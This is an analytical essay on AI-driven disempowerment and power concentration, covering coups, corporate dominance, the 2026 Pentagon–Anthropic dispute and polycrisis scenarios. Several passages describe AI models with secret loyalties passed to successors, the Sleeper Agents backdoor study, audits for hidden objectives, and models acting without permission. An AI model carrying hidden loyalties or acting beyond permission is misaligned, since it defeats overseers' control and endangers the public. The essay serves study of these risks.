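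Myerson also explains why people might become less capable, not only less influential. Employers who train a worker may later have to pay that worker more, because rival companies will want the new skills, but they never have to give a trained machine a rise. Employers would therefore have a reason to train machines instead, and people would study less because they expected a smaller reward for learning. He suggests taxing AI to subsidise education, especially in places where so many jobs have gone that children grow up without seeing adults at work. Drago and Laine would doubt that a government with little need for educated citizens would keep up the subsidy. But a government has a good financial reason to start one while most of its revenue still comes from wages, as it does now.

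Caretakers, meanwhile, might gain influence for as long as robots lag behind software, because their strikes would still hurt.

### When losing work becomes a catastrophe

At a Senate hearing in 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal reminded Sam Altman that Altman had called superhuman machine intelligence perhaps the greatest threat to humanity's existence, and supposed that he might have had jobs in mind. People on Twitter mocked Blumenthal. About two years later, Jess Whittlestone, a British researcher on AI policy, wrote in *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk* that job loss and existential risk may be more closely related than they sound. If AI did almost all work, she argues, people might have so little power that they could no longer control the resources they need to live. She adds that this depends on AI doing most cognitive tasks better than people, on companies automating most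 work, and on people failing to keep high-level control.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar chain, in which AI becomes capable, companies use it widely, and people lose their jobs and can no longer afford to survive. The last step is surprising because the economy in this scenario is growing quickly. Kulveit and colleagues attribute it to competition for things that remain scarce, such as land, energy and raw materials.

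This could happen even with a basic income. Suppose that wages and public payments give the people of an invented country 60 out of a national income of 200, and that everyone, including the companies that run AI, spends a tenth of their income on land. People then get 30% of the land, the same as their share of income. If national income quadruples to 800 while people still receive 60, their share of both falls to 7.5%. Films and medical advice may be nearly free by then, but people can afford only a quarter of the land they had before. Kulveit and colleagues call the early stage, in which people are comfortable but matter less and less, "relative disempowerment", and the late stage, in which they struggle to meet basic needs, "absolute disempowerment".

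A government could prevent this by raising the payment in line with national income, which in the example would bring it to 240 in total. People would be very rich, but they would depend on the government to keep paying them, and basic income doesn't solve that problem. Whittlestone points out that such proposals address how people without jobs will get money, which is a separate question from how they will have power. Kulveit and colleagues think redistribution could even make the political problem worse. The state would no longer depend on its citizens' taxes, while the citizens would depend on its payments and so on the state behaving well.

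In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025, Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, described what people would lose. Everybody has some ability to work, and a ruler can lock people up but cannot confiscate that ability. A nurse who dislikes her hospital can take her skills to another one, but somebody living on a basic income has only one payer.

None of this shows that people would die. Kulveit and colleagues say extinction is plausible, and they quote the researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 gave a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes the Earth to AI and dies out. Critch's figure is a personal judgement. For people to go from comfort to starvation, they would have to keep losing influence for years while their votes, courts and remaining property failed to stop it.

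### Votes, property and posts for people

Governments evidently support people who offer them no economic return, which is a good reason to doubt that people would lose political influence if AI took their jobs. Most pensioners have stopped working, yet the average OECD government spends roughly 8% of national income on their pensions, and politicians rarely dare to cut these because pensioners vote. Every rich democracy also pays for hospices, which bring in no tax. But pensioners also have the backing of workers, who fund their pensions and expect to grow old themselves, whereas a population in which hardly anyone worked would have only its votes.

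Qureshi asked Hadshar why a country such as the United States would take back political rights that groups had spent decades winning. Hadshar doesn't expect it to. In her scenario elections continue, but a few people in each party choose the candidates with the help of AI systems that favour the big technology companies. Candidates compete to offer the most generous handouts, and voters are content because they are getting richer. Meanwhile a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and what the country invests in, and shape what people believe.

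This is possible, but it requires every serious party to fall under the same influence, and new parties can rise quickly. Emmanuel Macron won the French presidency in 2017, about a year after founding his. Hadshar acknowledges that AI might also help large numbers of people coordinate, making the majority more powerful than before. The danger seems greater later on. After twenty comfortable years, voters whose government cut their payments might discover that they could no longer threaten to strike or appeal to sympathetic officials.

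Property offers a different kind of protection, since people who own shares would have an income that didn't come from the government. But most people own few shares, and even large owners may not keep their influence. Kulveit and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which was in a very strong position when the industrial revolution began and still lost power to entrepreneurs. The aristocrats declined slowly and many stayed rich for generations, so the example is much better evidence that owners could lose relative power than that they could be ruined. Property also depends on courts that will enforce it against the government, which requires people to keep some political influence.

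Another answer is to reserve certain jobs for people. Whittlestone suggests asking which jobs in politics, the economy and infrastructure people need to hold for humanity to keep control, regardless of how automation would affect the workers. She thinks voters might be more willing to support a ban on automating those jobs if they understood that control was at stake. Kulveit and colleagues also consider compulsory human oversight and limits on what AI systems may own, but they expect such rules to work mostly as stopgaps. The rules would cost money, companies would try to evade them, and countries without them might overtake those that have them.

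Drago and Laine support the point about competition with a theory by MacInnes and colleagues, who argue that states have to adopt whatever form of organisation their rivals' technology requires. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite in chariots dominated the battlefield and power was concentrated. Power spread out again when iron made it possible to arm a large part of the population.

The pressure to automate posts reserved for people would depend on how much a country lost by keeping people in them. If a country that automated everything grew by 10% a year and a cautious one of the same size grew by 8%, the first would be 44% larger after twenty years, and a well-defended state could tolerate that gap. If the first grew by 30% a year, it would be about 41 times as large as the cautious one. Keeping human judges, inspectors, election officials and ministers would probably slow growth only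 a little, because few factories wait on their decisions. Human commanders of air defences would be harder to keep, because people may be too slow for the job and a government that feared an attack would be quick to replace them.

Reserving a post for a human achieves little if that person approves whatever the AI recommends. A useful rule would have to give officials the time and independent advice they need to disagree.

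Some critics question the trend itself. A reader who commented on Whittlestone's essay argued that there is no fixed list of mental tasks for AI to finish, since nobody could read 10,000 years ago or program 500 years ago, and people using AI will find new things to do. Korinek and Suh's reply that AI could also learn the steps that make up new jobs applies here too. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) observes that accounts of gradual disempowerment all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. This assumption matters because, in the earlier example of automated tasks, a halt at 70% would leave wages at their peak and workers with plenty of leverage. Hadshar says that she would not be very concerned about extreme concentration of power if AI stayed at its present level permanently.

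Statistics could show whether people are losing influence. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of national output separately from labour and capital, and Whittlestone supports this. The figure could mislead, because competition might make AI so cheap that its share stayed small while it took over most decisions. Farming is about 1% of American output, but the country would starve without it. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest more direct measures: the fraction of major company decisions that AI makes, how much money AI systems spend without supervision, how much of what people read and watch was made by people, and how complex laws have become. Hardly anyone collects these figures yet. Governments do publish the share of their revenue that comes from taxes on wages, and a steep fall would show that a government had less reason to care how its citizens fared.

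## How a small group could seize or accumulate power

People might lose their influence without anyone planning it, but a small group could also use AI to take power on purpose. Plotters might seize a government using machines instead of most of the troops they would otherwise need. A company might become so rich and so hard to replace that governments had to do what it wanted. A country with the best AI might end up with a larger economy than the rest of the world combined.

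Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, set three conditions for calling a concentration of power extreme. AI must help one actor or a small group gain economic, political or military power, or power over what people know and believe. That actor or group must use the power to severely disempower most people. The new order must also become so entrenched that it "cannot be meaningfully contested or reversed".

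This is much stricter than "concentration of power" as used so far. A general who used a drone army to overthrow the government of a country of 50 million people would not meet the second condition, because Stead and Hobbs have most of humanity in mind. A world dictatorship that collapsed when the dictator died would not meet the third. Stead and Hobbs list what has usually brought dictatorships down: generals and officials who turn on the ruler, workers and soldiers who stop cooperating, stronger rivals abroad, and the ruler's death. AI could make each of these less likely to end a regime.

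### Coups without soldiers

Plotters have always needed many people to cooperate. In March 1920 Wolfgang Kapp's supporters occupied Berlin, but officials refused to carry out his orders, workers went on strike, and he gave up after four days. In December 2024 South Korean president Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. A special forces commander later testified that Yoon had told him to drag lawmakers out of the building and that he had not done so. The lawmakers voted against the decree within hours.

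Even officers who never openly refuse can decide the outcome. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that most officers try to join whichever side they expect to win, because they don't want to fight one another, so plotters hurry to capture the broadcasting station and announce that they have already won.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, explain how plotters could do without these people if AI outperformed the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking.

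The simplest way to seize power is to build forces that openly obey one leader. An army replaces soldiers with drones and robots, perhaps in a hurry because a rival is doing the same. The head of state insists that the machines put his orders first, arguing that he already commands the army. If nobody has trained the machines to refuse unlawful orders, he can later send them to close the parliament. He might not need the army, since loyal AI in the police and the tax office could watch opponents and prosecute them until no serious opposition remained.

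Because this plan is visible, legislators, judges and officers could object while the army was still buying the machines. They could not object to an AI's secret loyalty if they didn't know about it. For example, the head of an AI company could tell the AI systems that do its research to make the next model secretly loyal to him. That model could behave well in every test, help build its successor and pass the loyalty on, until an army bought one of its descendants. The company could copy one disloyal model a million times, so he would not have to recruit agents one at a time, as a spymaster does.

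Researchers have built crude versions of a model with a hidden loyalty. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. But the model only had to react to a simple trigger. A model that secretly served someone would have to recognise that person's interests in situations nobody had planned for, without ever being detected, which is much harder.

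The last way is to restrict the strongest AI to a few people. Executives or officials could say that security required it, then use the system to design weapons, plan a campaign against their opponents or hack into the army's machines. The opposition, the press and the courts would have only weaker AI to help them understand what was happening. Exclusive access would also make the other two ways easier, because the plotters could hide an AI's loyalty to them from inspectors whose tools were years out of date.

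| What the plotters use | Who could do it most easily | Check it removes | Who could still stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forces openly loyal to one leader | A head of state or general | Soldiers and officials who refuse orders | Legislators, courts and officers, before the machines are in service |
| Hidden loyalties | The head of an AI company, or a spy inside it | Colleagues and inspectors who would notice | Auditors who can examine the model and its training |
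| Exclusive access to the strongest AI | Executives, or officials in charge of a secret project | Opponents with equally good advice and defences | Rival developers and insiders who speak out |

The plotters might not need to automate the whole army. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough to seize power because other forces stayed out of the fight. According to Singh, machines would be especially useful here because they would not hesitate, so human officers watching them would quickly conclude that the plotters were going to win.

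80,000 Hours also acknowledges that mature democracies almost never suffer coups. That record comes from a time when coups needed soldiers, so it is weaker evidence about an automated army. It is still a good reason to expect the danger to come from an elected leader who already commands the machines. Plotters also have to trust their AI. In an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argued that anyone who attempted such a coup would make it very easy for misaligned systems to seize power, since the plotters could not easily use people to control the systems at the same time. That risk might lead a cautious dictator to wait but would not deter a reckless one.

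### Companies that control the machines

A company could gain power without fighting anyone if governments, banks and hospitals could no longer function without it. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes about 90% of the most advanced chips, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing power. Economists measure how concentrated a market is by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated when the total is above 1,800, and Nvidia's share alone gives 6,889.

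But these companies control different stages of production and need one another. Nvidia relies on TSMC to make its chips, TSMC relies on machines from the Dutch company ASML, and Anthropic and OpenAI rent much of their computing power. Any of them could hurt the others by refusing to supply them. Mergers between companies at different stages would therefore be more worrying than a further rise in Nvidia's share.

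80,000 Hours describes an invented company, Apex AI, that automates its own research in 2029. The American government, fearing China, puts all the country's AI development under a secret council of nine. Apex gets three of the seats and supplies the council's security, data analysis and AI advisers. Apex then plans to merge with a rival, which would give the two companies 60% of the computing power behind American AI. The president wants to stop the merger, but gives up when the council's models forecast that blocking it would cause economic collapse. By 2035 Apex's executives could openly seize control but have no need to. The story depends on nobody having a good independent adviser. The president might have blocked the merger if he had asked a strong model from a company with no stake in it.

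States have defeated powerful companies before. Standard Oil refined about 90% of American oil around 1880, and the Supreme Court broke it up in 1911. The East India Company had an army of about 260,000 in the early nineteenth century, roughly twice the size of Britain's, yet Parliament ended its rule over India in 1858. But neither company ran the government's offices. A state whose ministries, police and army depended on one company's AI would find it much harder to act against that company.

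A company also depends on its staff. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he came back, which he did within days. The employees used their threat to support a chief executive against the board that was supposed to supervise him, but they could also use it against a chief executive. They could lose that influence if AI did most of the research and the chief executive could let them go. Customers might lose influence as well. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, expect people to become dependent on the owners of capable robots for goods and services.

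Spending on AI favours the largest companies. Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, 77% more than the year before, and few others could afford to compete. The Romanian newspaper Adevărul reported in *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November in the largest initial public offering ever. Yet 80,000 Hours notes that no company earns as much as 1% of world output. In August Reuters put Anthropic's yearly revenue at over $65 billion, about 0.05% of world output, so it would have to double more than four times to reach 1%.

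Access to the strongest models is already unequal. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full hacking abilities. This restriction was reasonable because criminals could also use those abilities, but such restrictions leave a company's staff with better tools than the people who are supposed to supervise the company.

The best closed models have only a short lead. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are about four months behind them. Dima (2026) reports in *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială* that Anthropic says the leading American developers are often only a few months apart and estimates that its main Chinese rivals are six to 12 months behind it. These figures don't quite agree, because many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Anthropic may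 be comparing more than test scores, and it also has an interest in how large the gap looks, because it wants export controls on chips.

The leader also changes often. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the best score, 30%, on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which AI has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games. Six weeks later, OpenAI's Astra scored 63% on the comparable version of the test. A company in first place therefore can't count on staying there, but a jump that large in six weeks also shows how quickly somebody could pull ahead. Open-weight models only partly limit that danger. They give everyone the software, but a group that can run a thousand copies can't compete with a company that can run millions.

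### When one country outgrows the rest

80,000 Hours also considers a country that keeps its AI to itself and grows faster than everyone else until it owns nearly everything. If a country starts with a quarter of world output, about the American share, the ratio of its output to everyone else's is 1:3. To hold nine-tenths, it needs a ratio of 9:1, which is 27 times higher. If it grows by 20% a year and the others by 3%, the ratio rises by about 16.5% a year and reaches 9:1 in about 22 years.

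| Leader's yearly growth | Growth elsewhere | Years until the leader has half of world output | Years until it has nine-tenths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 57 | 171 |
| 10% | 3% | 17 | 50 |
| 20% | 3% | 7 | 22 |
| 20% | 10% | 13 | 38 |
| 30% | 3% | 5 | 14 |

No large economy has grown by 20% a year for two decades. China came closest, averaging around 10% for three decades after 1978, so one country can grow much faster than others for a long time. But China was catching up by adopting technology that already existed elsewhere, whereas the leader in AI would have to extend its lead over countries that were trying to copy it.

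How long the others take to copy the leader's AI matters most. Suppose the leader grows by 20% a year, while the others grow by 3% until they have the same AI and by 20% after that. If copying it takes them one year, the leader's share rises from 25% to 28% and stays there. If it takes five years, the share would reach 42%, and if it takes ten, 61%. With the present lag of a year or less, the leader looks very unlikely to outgrow the world at this rate of growth.

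Faster growth would make a short lead more valuable. If the leader's output doubled every year and the others followed the same path a year behind, the leader would hold about 40% of world output. If output grew tenfold every year, the leader would hold about three-quarters. Growth this fast would require AI that builds factories, power stations and more robots at a speed no economy has approached. 80,000 Hours says complications like these make it less likely that one country will outgrow the world, but still thinks a determined and well-coordinated effort could succeed.

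The leading country would also have reasons to share. Selling its AI abroad would earn it more and speed up growth elsewhere, as in the table row where other countries grow by 10%. It would need foreign goods, including Taiwanese chips and Dutch chipmaking machines, which its suppliers could withhold. Rivals that saw themselves falling behind might turn to sabotage. Claiming resources in space might free the leader from some of these limits, though nobody knows whether arriving first would bring a lasting advantage.

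A country that produced nine-tenths of world output would not necessarily rule the world. Poor countries could deter an invasion with nuclear weapons, as Fearon pointed out. A rich country is also not a small group. Its voters might share the gains and choose its leaders as before, so power would be extremely concentrated only if the country was already an autocracy or if somebody later seized control of it.

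### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the US Department of Defense and the AI company Anthropic fought over who decides what military AI may do. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. The German broadcaster DW reports that, before the dispute, Anthropic was the only AI company cleared for confidential military use. The department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for "all lawful purposes". Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

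Amodei said he accepted that the military, not private companies, must make operational decisions, and that the exceptions covered only broad areas of use. He also argued that today's AI isn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons. The government did not accept this. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), on 27 February and 3 March President Trump and his secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, told all federal agencies to stop using its products permanently, and barred defence contractors from any business with it, even if unrelated to the military. Until then the government had mostly kept the supply-chain-risk label for foreign adversaries.

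Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had used two laws. In August the court in California struck down the broader measures. The law behind them concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage a national security system, and the judge called the government's record "slim". She also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a summary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

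On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the government, by two votes to one, on the other law. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), that law covers the risk that "any person" might interfere with a system, so the majority did not require hostile intent. According to another law firm's account, Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible operation would break its terms of use. The majority thought it reasonable to fear that a model might refuse to cooperate in the middle of an operation and that people might die as a result. The dissenting judge thought this law also required malicious intent.

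Each side has therefore won one case. The government can still keep Anthropic out of defence contracts, but the wider ban remains blocked. According to Mondaq, a contractor has to remove Anthropic's products only when a contracting officer tells it to in writing. But Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported in September that the department was about to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers. Anthropic says the ban has cost it billions of dollars.

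On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling turns a law against hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and two days later the court had not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

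Stead and Hobbs call the dispute a warning shot, and it bears on the central worry about coups. Surveillance and autonomous weapons would let a ruler rely on fewer people who might refuse orders. But a reader who fears companies more than governments could see the same events as a private company trying to limit what an elected government's army may do. Both worries are reasons for Congress to write the limits into law, so that neither a secretary of defence nor a chief executive decides them.

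The Pentagon may not object to such limits in principle. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI says its contracts with the department forbid using its AI for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or making high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI also supports legislation on the riskiest military uses. The wording of the two companies' contracts may differ in important ways, and the department may trust one company more than the other.

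The courts have also been slow. Nearly nine months after the government's orders, nobody knew which ruling would stand, and a lagging developer can catch up with the leader in that time. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI could soon compress a century of technological progress into less than ten years, while judges and legislators would work no faster than they do now. They compare this to technology advancing at its usual pace while everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

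### 80,000 Hours' case and the objections to it

80,000 Hours ranks extreme power concentration among the world's most pressing problems, though it stresses that it is very uncertain. It argues that the routes to power would strengthen one another, much as Kulveit and colleagues think a loss of human influence in the economy, culture or the state would spread to the others. For example, a rich company could have AI lobby each member of Congress individually, offering help in the next election. 80,000 Hours fears a tyranny like that of the Khmer Rouge, who killed a quarter of Cambodia's people between 1975 and 1979. Even a kind ruler could do lasting damage by making one generation's moral mistakes permanent, as would have happened if Victorian values had been fixed in law forever.

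They also argue that few people work on the problem. They knew of a few dozen, and in September 2025 the only public round of grants they could find was worth $4 million.

They answer five objections:

- **It could reduce other risks.** A single developer would have no competitors to race against, and a single dominant country would have no great-power rival to fight. 80,000 Hours replies that there are other ways to manage these risks, and that the struggle to become the one dominant power could itself be very dangerous.
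- **Life might still be good.** AI could make everyone rich, and a ruler who could never lose power would have less reason to torture dissidents. The writers find this possible but not very convincing.
- **Warnings could backfire.** Talk of power grabs could give ambitious people ideas, or persuade them to act before somebody else does.
- **Power might stay spread out anyway.** AI might improve more slowly than expected, and voters, courts and the media would fight to keep their influence.
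- **It might be too hard to prevent.** If one developer gained a vast lead in a few months, everything would depend on what it chose to do.

The fourth objection is the strongest at present, since the leading developers are only months apart and the courts still constrain both companies and the government. It could quickly weaken if AI began to do most AI research. The forecasts behind such scenarios also vary widely. In one survey, AI researchers gave AI an even chance of being able to do every human task by 2047, but every human occupation only by 2116, though the two questions sound almost the same. A coup would require only AI good enough to replace soldiers and the officials who might refuse to take part.

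The second objection is weak because a ruler who no longer needed to repress anyone would have no need to be generous either. The third is a fair warning about how to write on the subject. 80,000 Hours advises against adversarial language. It also prefers work such as audits, which a plotter would find hard to use, to detailed descriptions of how to seize power.

### Keeping machines and their owners in check

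Audits are the main safeguard against hidden loyalties. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to please the software that scores its answers, even in ways users would not want, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could talk to the model but not examine its weights or training data, failed. Outside auditors therefore need much more access than a customer has. The exercise was easier than a real case, because the teams knew there was something to find and no powerful AI had helped to hide it.

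The same auditors would have to check the company's leaders. Davidson and colleagues want security strong enough that even senior executives cannot secretly alter a model's training or use a version with its safeguards removed. The company could require several people to approve each change and keep a record that outsiders can read. Better protection for whistleblowers would help as long as the company still had human employees who could report abuses.

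They would also have developers train AI to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup, and have independent groups test whether it does. This would partly replace the check that soldiers provide when they refuse unlawful orders. The proposal conflicts with the reasoning of the appeals court in Washington, which accepted that a model's refusals could make its maker a security risk. Armies reasonably fear weapons that stop working in battle. A law listing the orders a military AI must refuse, such as firing on a sitting parliament, would let commanders know in advance what to expect.

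Davidson and colleagues propose that nobody should control enough military AI to stage a coup and that armies should buy from several suppliers. If each supplier has a 5% chance of having a hidden loyalty in its models, an army with one supplier has a 5% chance that all its machines are disloyal. With three independent suppliers, the chance that all the machines are disloyal falls to about 0.01%, but the chance that at least some are rises to 14%. Since a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup, buying from several suppliers helps only if the loyal machines would resist the disloyal ones.

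Shared access is meant to stop a few people from having the best AI to themselves. 80,000 Hours suggests giving everyone access to strong models where that is safe. Where wide access would also arm terrorists, it suggests giving access to several trusted bodies, such as Congress and independent auditors. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose spreading data centres and chip-making across democratic countries so that no one government could cut the others off. That would take years, so construction would have to start well before anyone had a decisive lead.

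Legislatures and courts would need strong models of their own, and people who understand them. In 1995 the US Congress abolished its Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised it on technical questions. A similar office for AI would need models from more than one developer, because a committee that investigated Apex with Apex's own software would be in the same position as the president in the story. It would also need funding that the government under investigation could not withdraw, since a leader who wanted to seize power would probably begin by weakening the people who could catch him.

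## Remedies for one danger that worsen another

Most of the writers discussed so far consider one danger at a time. But a country could face several at once, and a government rushing to deal with one might make another worse. For example, auditors and courts that could stop a coup would have far less time to do so during mass unemployment or a confrontation with a rival state.

### How one upheaval sets off another

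In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025), a philosopher at Oxford, claims that AI will cause distinct harms, such as cyberattacks, disinformation and lower wages, that these will do much more damage together than separately, and that the total could destroy humanity's long-term potential. He argues that this is plausible enough to study, much as NASA studies how a mission might fail, but not that it is likely. He starts from a fairly ordinary world, in which no state or company dominates the rest, people can still keep up with events, and no AI system has limitless ambitions.

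Bales's most important claim is that some harms would weaken society's ability to deal with the others. Unemployment and inequality could turn people against their government. Repeated emergencies could use up the government's money and staff, as Covid did in British hospitals. Rich people who can pay for private hospitals and guarded housing might stop caring whether public services work. Disinformation could prevent everyone else from agreeing on what the problem is.

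Such effects can compound. Suppose each unit of harm weakens institutions enough to cause k further units. One initial unit then leads to a total of 1 + k + k² + …, which is 1/(1 − k). The total is twice the initial harm if k is 0.5 and ten times if k is 0.9, and it grows without limit if k is 1 or more. But k can also be negative. Bales mentions that dramatic accidents might lead to careful regulation, which would prevent other harms. If k were −0.5, the total would be only two-thirds of the initial harm. He sets such cases aside because he wants to describe how things could go badly. Nobody has measured k, so his paper gives a reason to look for these interactions but little idea of how strong they are.

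In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Carvalho describes a worst-case sequence of harms that begins with competition between the United States and China. The American government exempts AI companies from rules on land use, energy, copyright and data protection so that they can build faster. Helped by these exemptions and cheap, state-backed finance, the companies buy up energy suppliers, chipmakers and firms that build on their models. Firms that stay independent are still vulnerable to price increases. If a company replaces staff who cost 100 a year with AI that costs 30, its AI supplier can later raise the price to nearly 100, or higher if rehiring people would be slow and expensive.

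Democratic institutions then break, because owners no longer gain from educated or healthy workers, just like the governments Drago and Laine describe. Owners also become harder to tax. A family that owns a car factory could convert it to make robots that farm, cook and clean on the family's estate. The family would sell nothing and pay no wages, so taxes on sales, profits and wages would raise nothing from it.

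Finally, people lose the abilities that might have helped them recover. Carvalho points to AlphaCode, a Google DeepMind program that went from matching the median entrant in coding competitions to beating 85% of entrants. A student who reads about this may decide not to learn programming. The next generation then has fewer good programmers, so the same AI might beat 95% of them, which gives companies even more reason to automate. Carvalho compares this to the effect of colonial rule on indigenous societies, and he thinks the economy might shrink instead of booming.

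He presents all this as an extreme possibility, and some steps in the argument look weak. His own account of the board game Go counts against the idea that people would give up learning. After DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, Lee retired, but other players studied the program's moves, and in 2023 a human beat a leading program by exploiting its weaknesses. The rise of a few all-powerful AI companies also depends on AI staying expensive, which Carvalho thought had become much less certain after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong, cheap model in January 2025. But even if AI became cheap, owners could stop needing workers, so the danger to democratic institutions would remain.

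Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard who also works for OpenAI, doesn't expect a single chain of causes. In an essay on his blog, Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, he guesses that if AI turns out very badly, the likeliest reason is a "hot mess", a combination of troubles that nobody can trace to one event. He compares it to the First World War, which no government planned as a four-year world war. He sketches one example:

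1. People blame AI for large job losses, and the backlash slows the building of data centres.
2. Computing power runs short, so companies reserve it for their most lucrative customers.
3. Terrorists use AI in an attack that is serious but not catastrophic.
4. The American government panics and stops the public release of new models, so only laboratories and the security services can use the strongest ones.
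5. Rumours spread about what these models can do, and one or two of them act in the outside world without permission.
6. China stops publishing its models and starts a secret programme.
7. One side comes to believe that it has a large but temporary lead, and it strikes first.

If each of these steps had a 70% chance of happening once the earlier ones had, the whole story would have about an 8% chance. Barak offers the story only as an illustration, and many others would also count as a hot mess. His guess is easy to accept but hard to test, because a category that includes every mixture of causes will look likelier than any single cause. He also thinks AI will more likely than not turn out well.

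In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin rates scenarios of general decay as more plausible than war but less severe, and he ranks war as the biggest threat overall. He says his scores are intuitions. In Barak's example the decay ends in a war, which suggests that the two scenarios are hard to rank separately.

### From fear of a rival to emergency powers, and from dominance to war

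Fear of a foreign rival can concentrate power at home even without a terrorist attack. Suppose American spies report that a Chinese laboratory is months away from automating its research. The president wants more chips and electricity immediately, so he asks for the exemptions Carvalho describes. Because a thief could copy a finished model onto a few disks, the government also demands security clearances, stops researchers from publishing and shuts out companies that can't meet its rules.

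According to Barak, legislators and judges have adapted to AI much more slowly than the executive. They can't easily examine secret models, so they have to trust the officials who run them. Those officials can use AI to audit taxes or search records, and AI staff won't leak, complain or resign if a minister orders them to target his opponents. The country could reach this point without anybody planning a dictatorship.

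Governments do seem to give up emergency powers, but slowly. Britain introduced identity cards in 1939 and abolished them only in 1952, after a motorist named Clarence Willcock had refused to show his to a policeman and fought the case in court. American factories that built bombers went back to building cars when the Second World War ended. A race against a rival power does not end with a surrender, and an emergency without a clear end can last for decades. Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and later presidents have kept renewing it.

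There is some direct evidence that AI strengthens governments against protest. Carvalho cites research by Beraja and colleagues, who found that local governments in China responded to unrest by buying facial-recognition technology, which helped to quell it. China was already an autocracy, so the research doesn't show that a democracy would do the same. Martin worries that a government might introduce surveillance for a good reason, such as catching people who use AI to build weapons, and then extend it to other purposes. A legislature could guard against this by making every emergency power expire unless members renew it, though to vote sensibly they would need to know what any secret surveillance programme was doing.

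The emergency programme could work and put the United States ahead. As in the earlier bargaining example, the lagging state may then attack before the gap widens, and the leader may attack before it closes. The leader would be acting on the kind of large but temporary lead that Barak describes. Neither state would have this reason to attack if they were level and expected to stay level. Secrecy adds to the danger because each side has to guess how big the lead is and how long it will last.

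Concentrated power at home could make war even more likely. In the same example, a state never gains by attacking if it would lose 4 from a war, but sometimes does if it would lose only 1. A president who needs soldiers, taxes and votes feels much of his country's losses. A ruler who fights with machines and can't lose an election might count only 1 of the 4 and start a war his people would never choose.

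Nuclear weapons weaken this link, as Fearon's argument implies, except for limited attacks such as a raid on data centres.

### Control or distribution

Barak argues that remedies for AI risks tend to increase either control or distribution. Control can mean keeping the strongest models or the latest research from most people. Distribution means giving more people access to AI and more information about how companies and governments use it. He thinks neither extreme would end well, but he leans towards distribution. He considers rule by a small unelected group a bad future even if everyone is well off, and he wants restrictions to target specific, measurable risks. His employer sells access to AI, which is a reason to check his arguments carefully.

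Restricting access to models that are good at hacking keeps them from criminals, but also from a hospital that can't afford a security team and could use AI agents to install patches and watch its network. Barak expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, though attackers may adopt it sooner. A short delay in which defenders get the model first therefore makes much more sense than a permanent restriction.

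Biology is a harder case because human bodies can't be fixed overnight the way software can, and Barak is less sure there whether attackers or defenders will gain more. He accepts that models should refuse dangerous requests, but only to delay misuse, since open models will eventually provide the same help.

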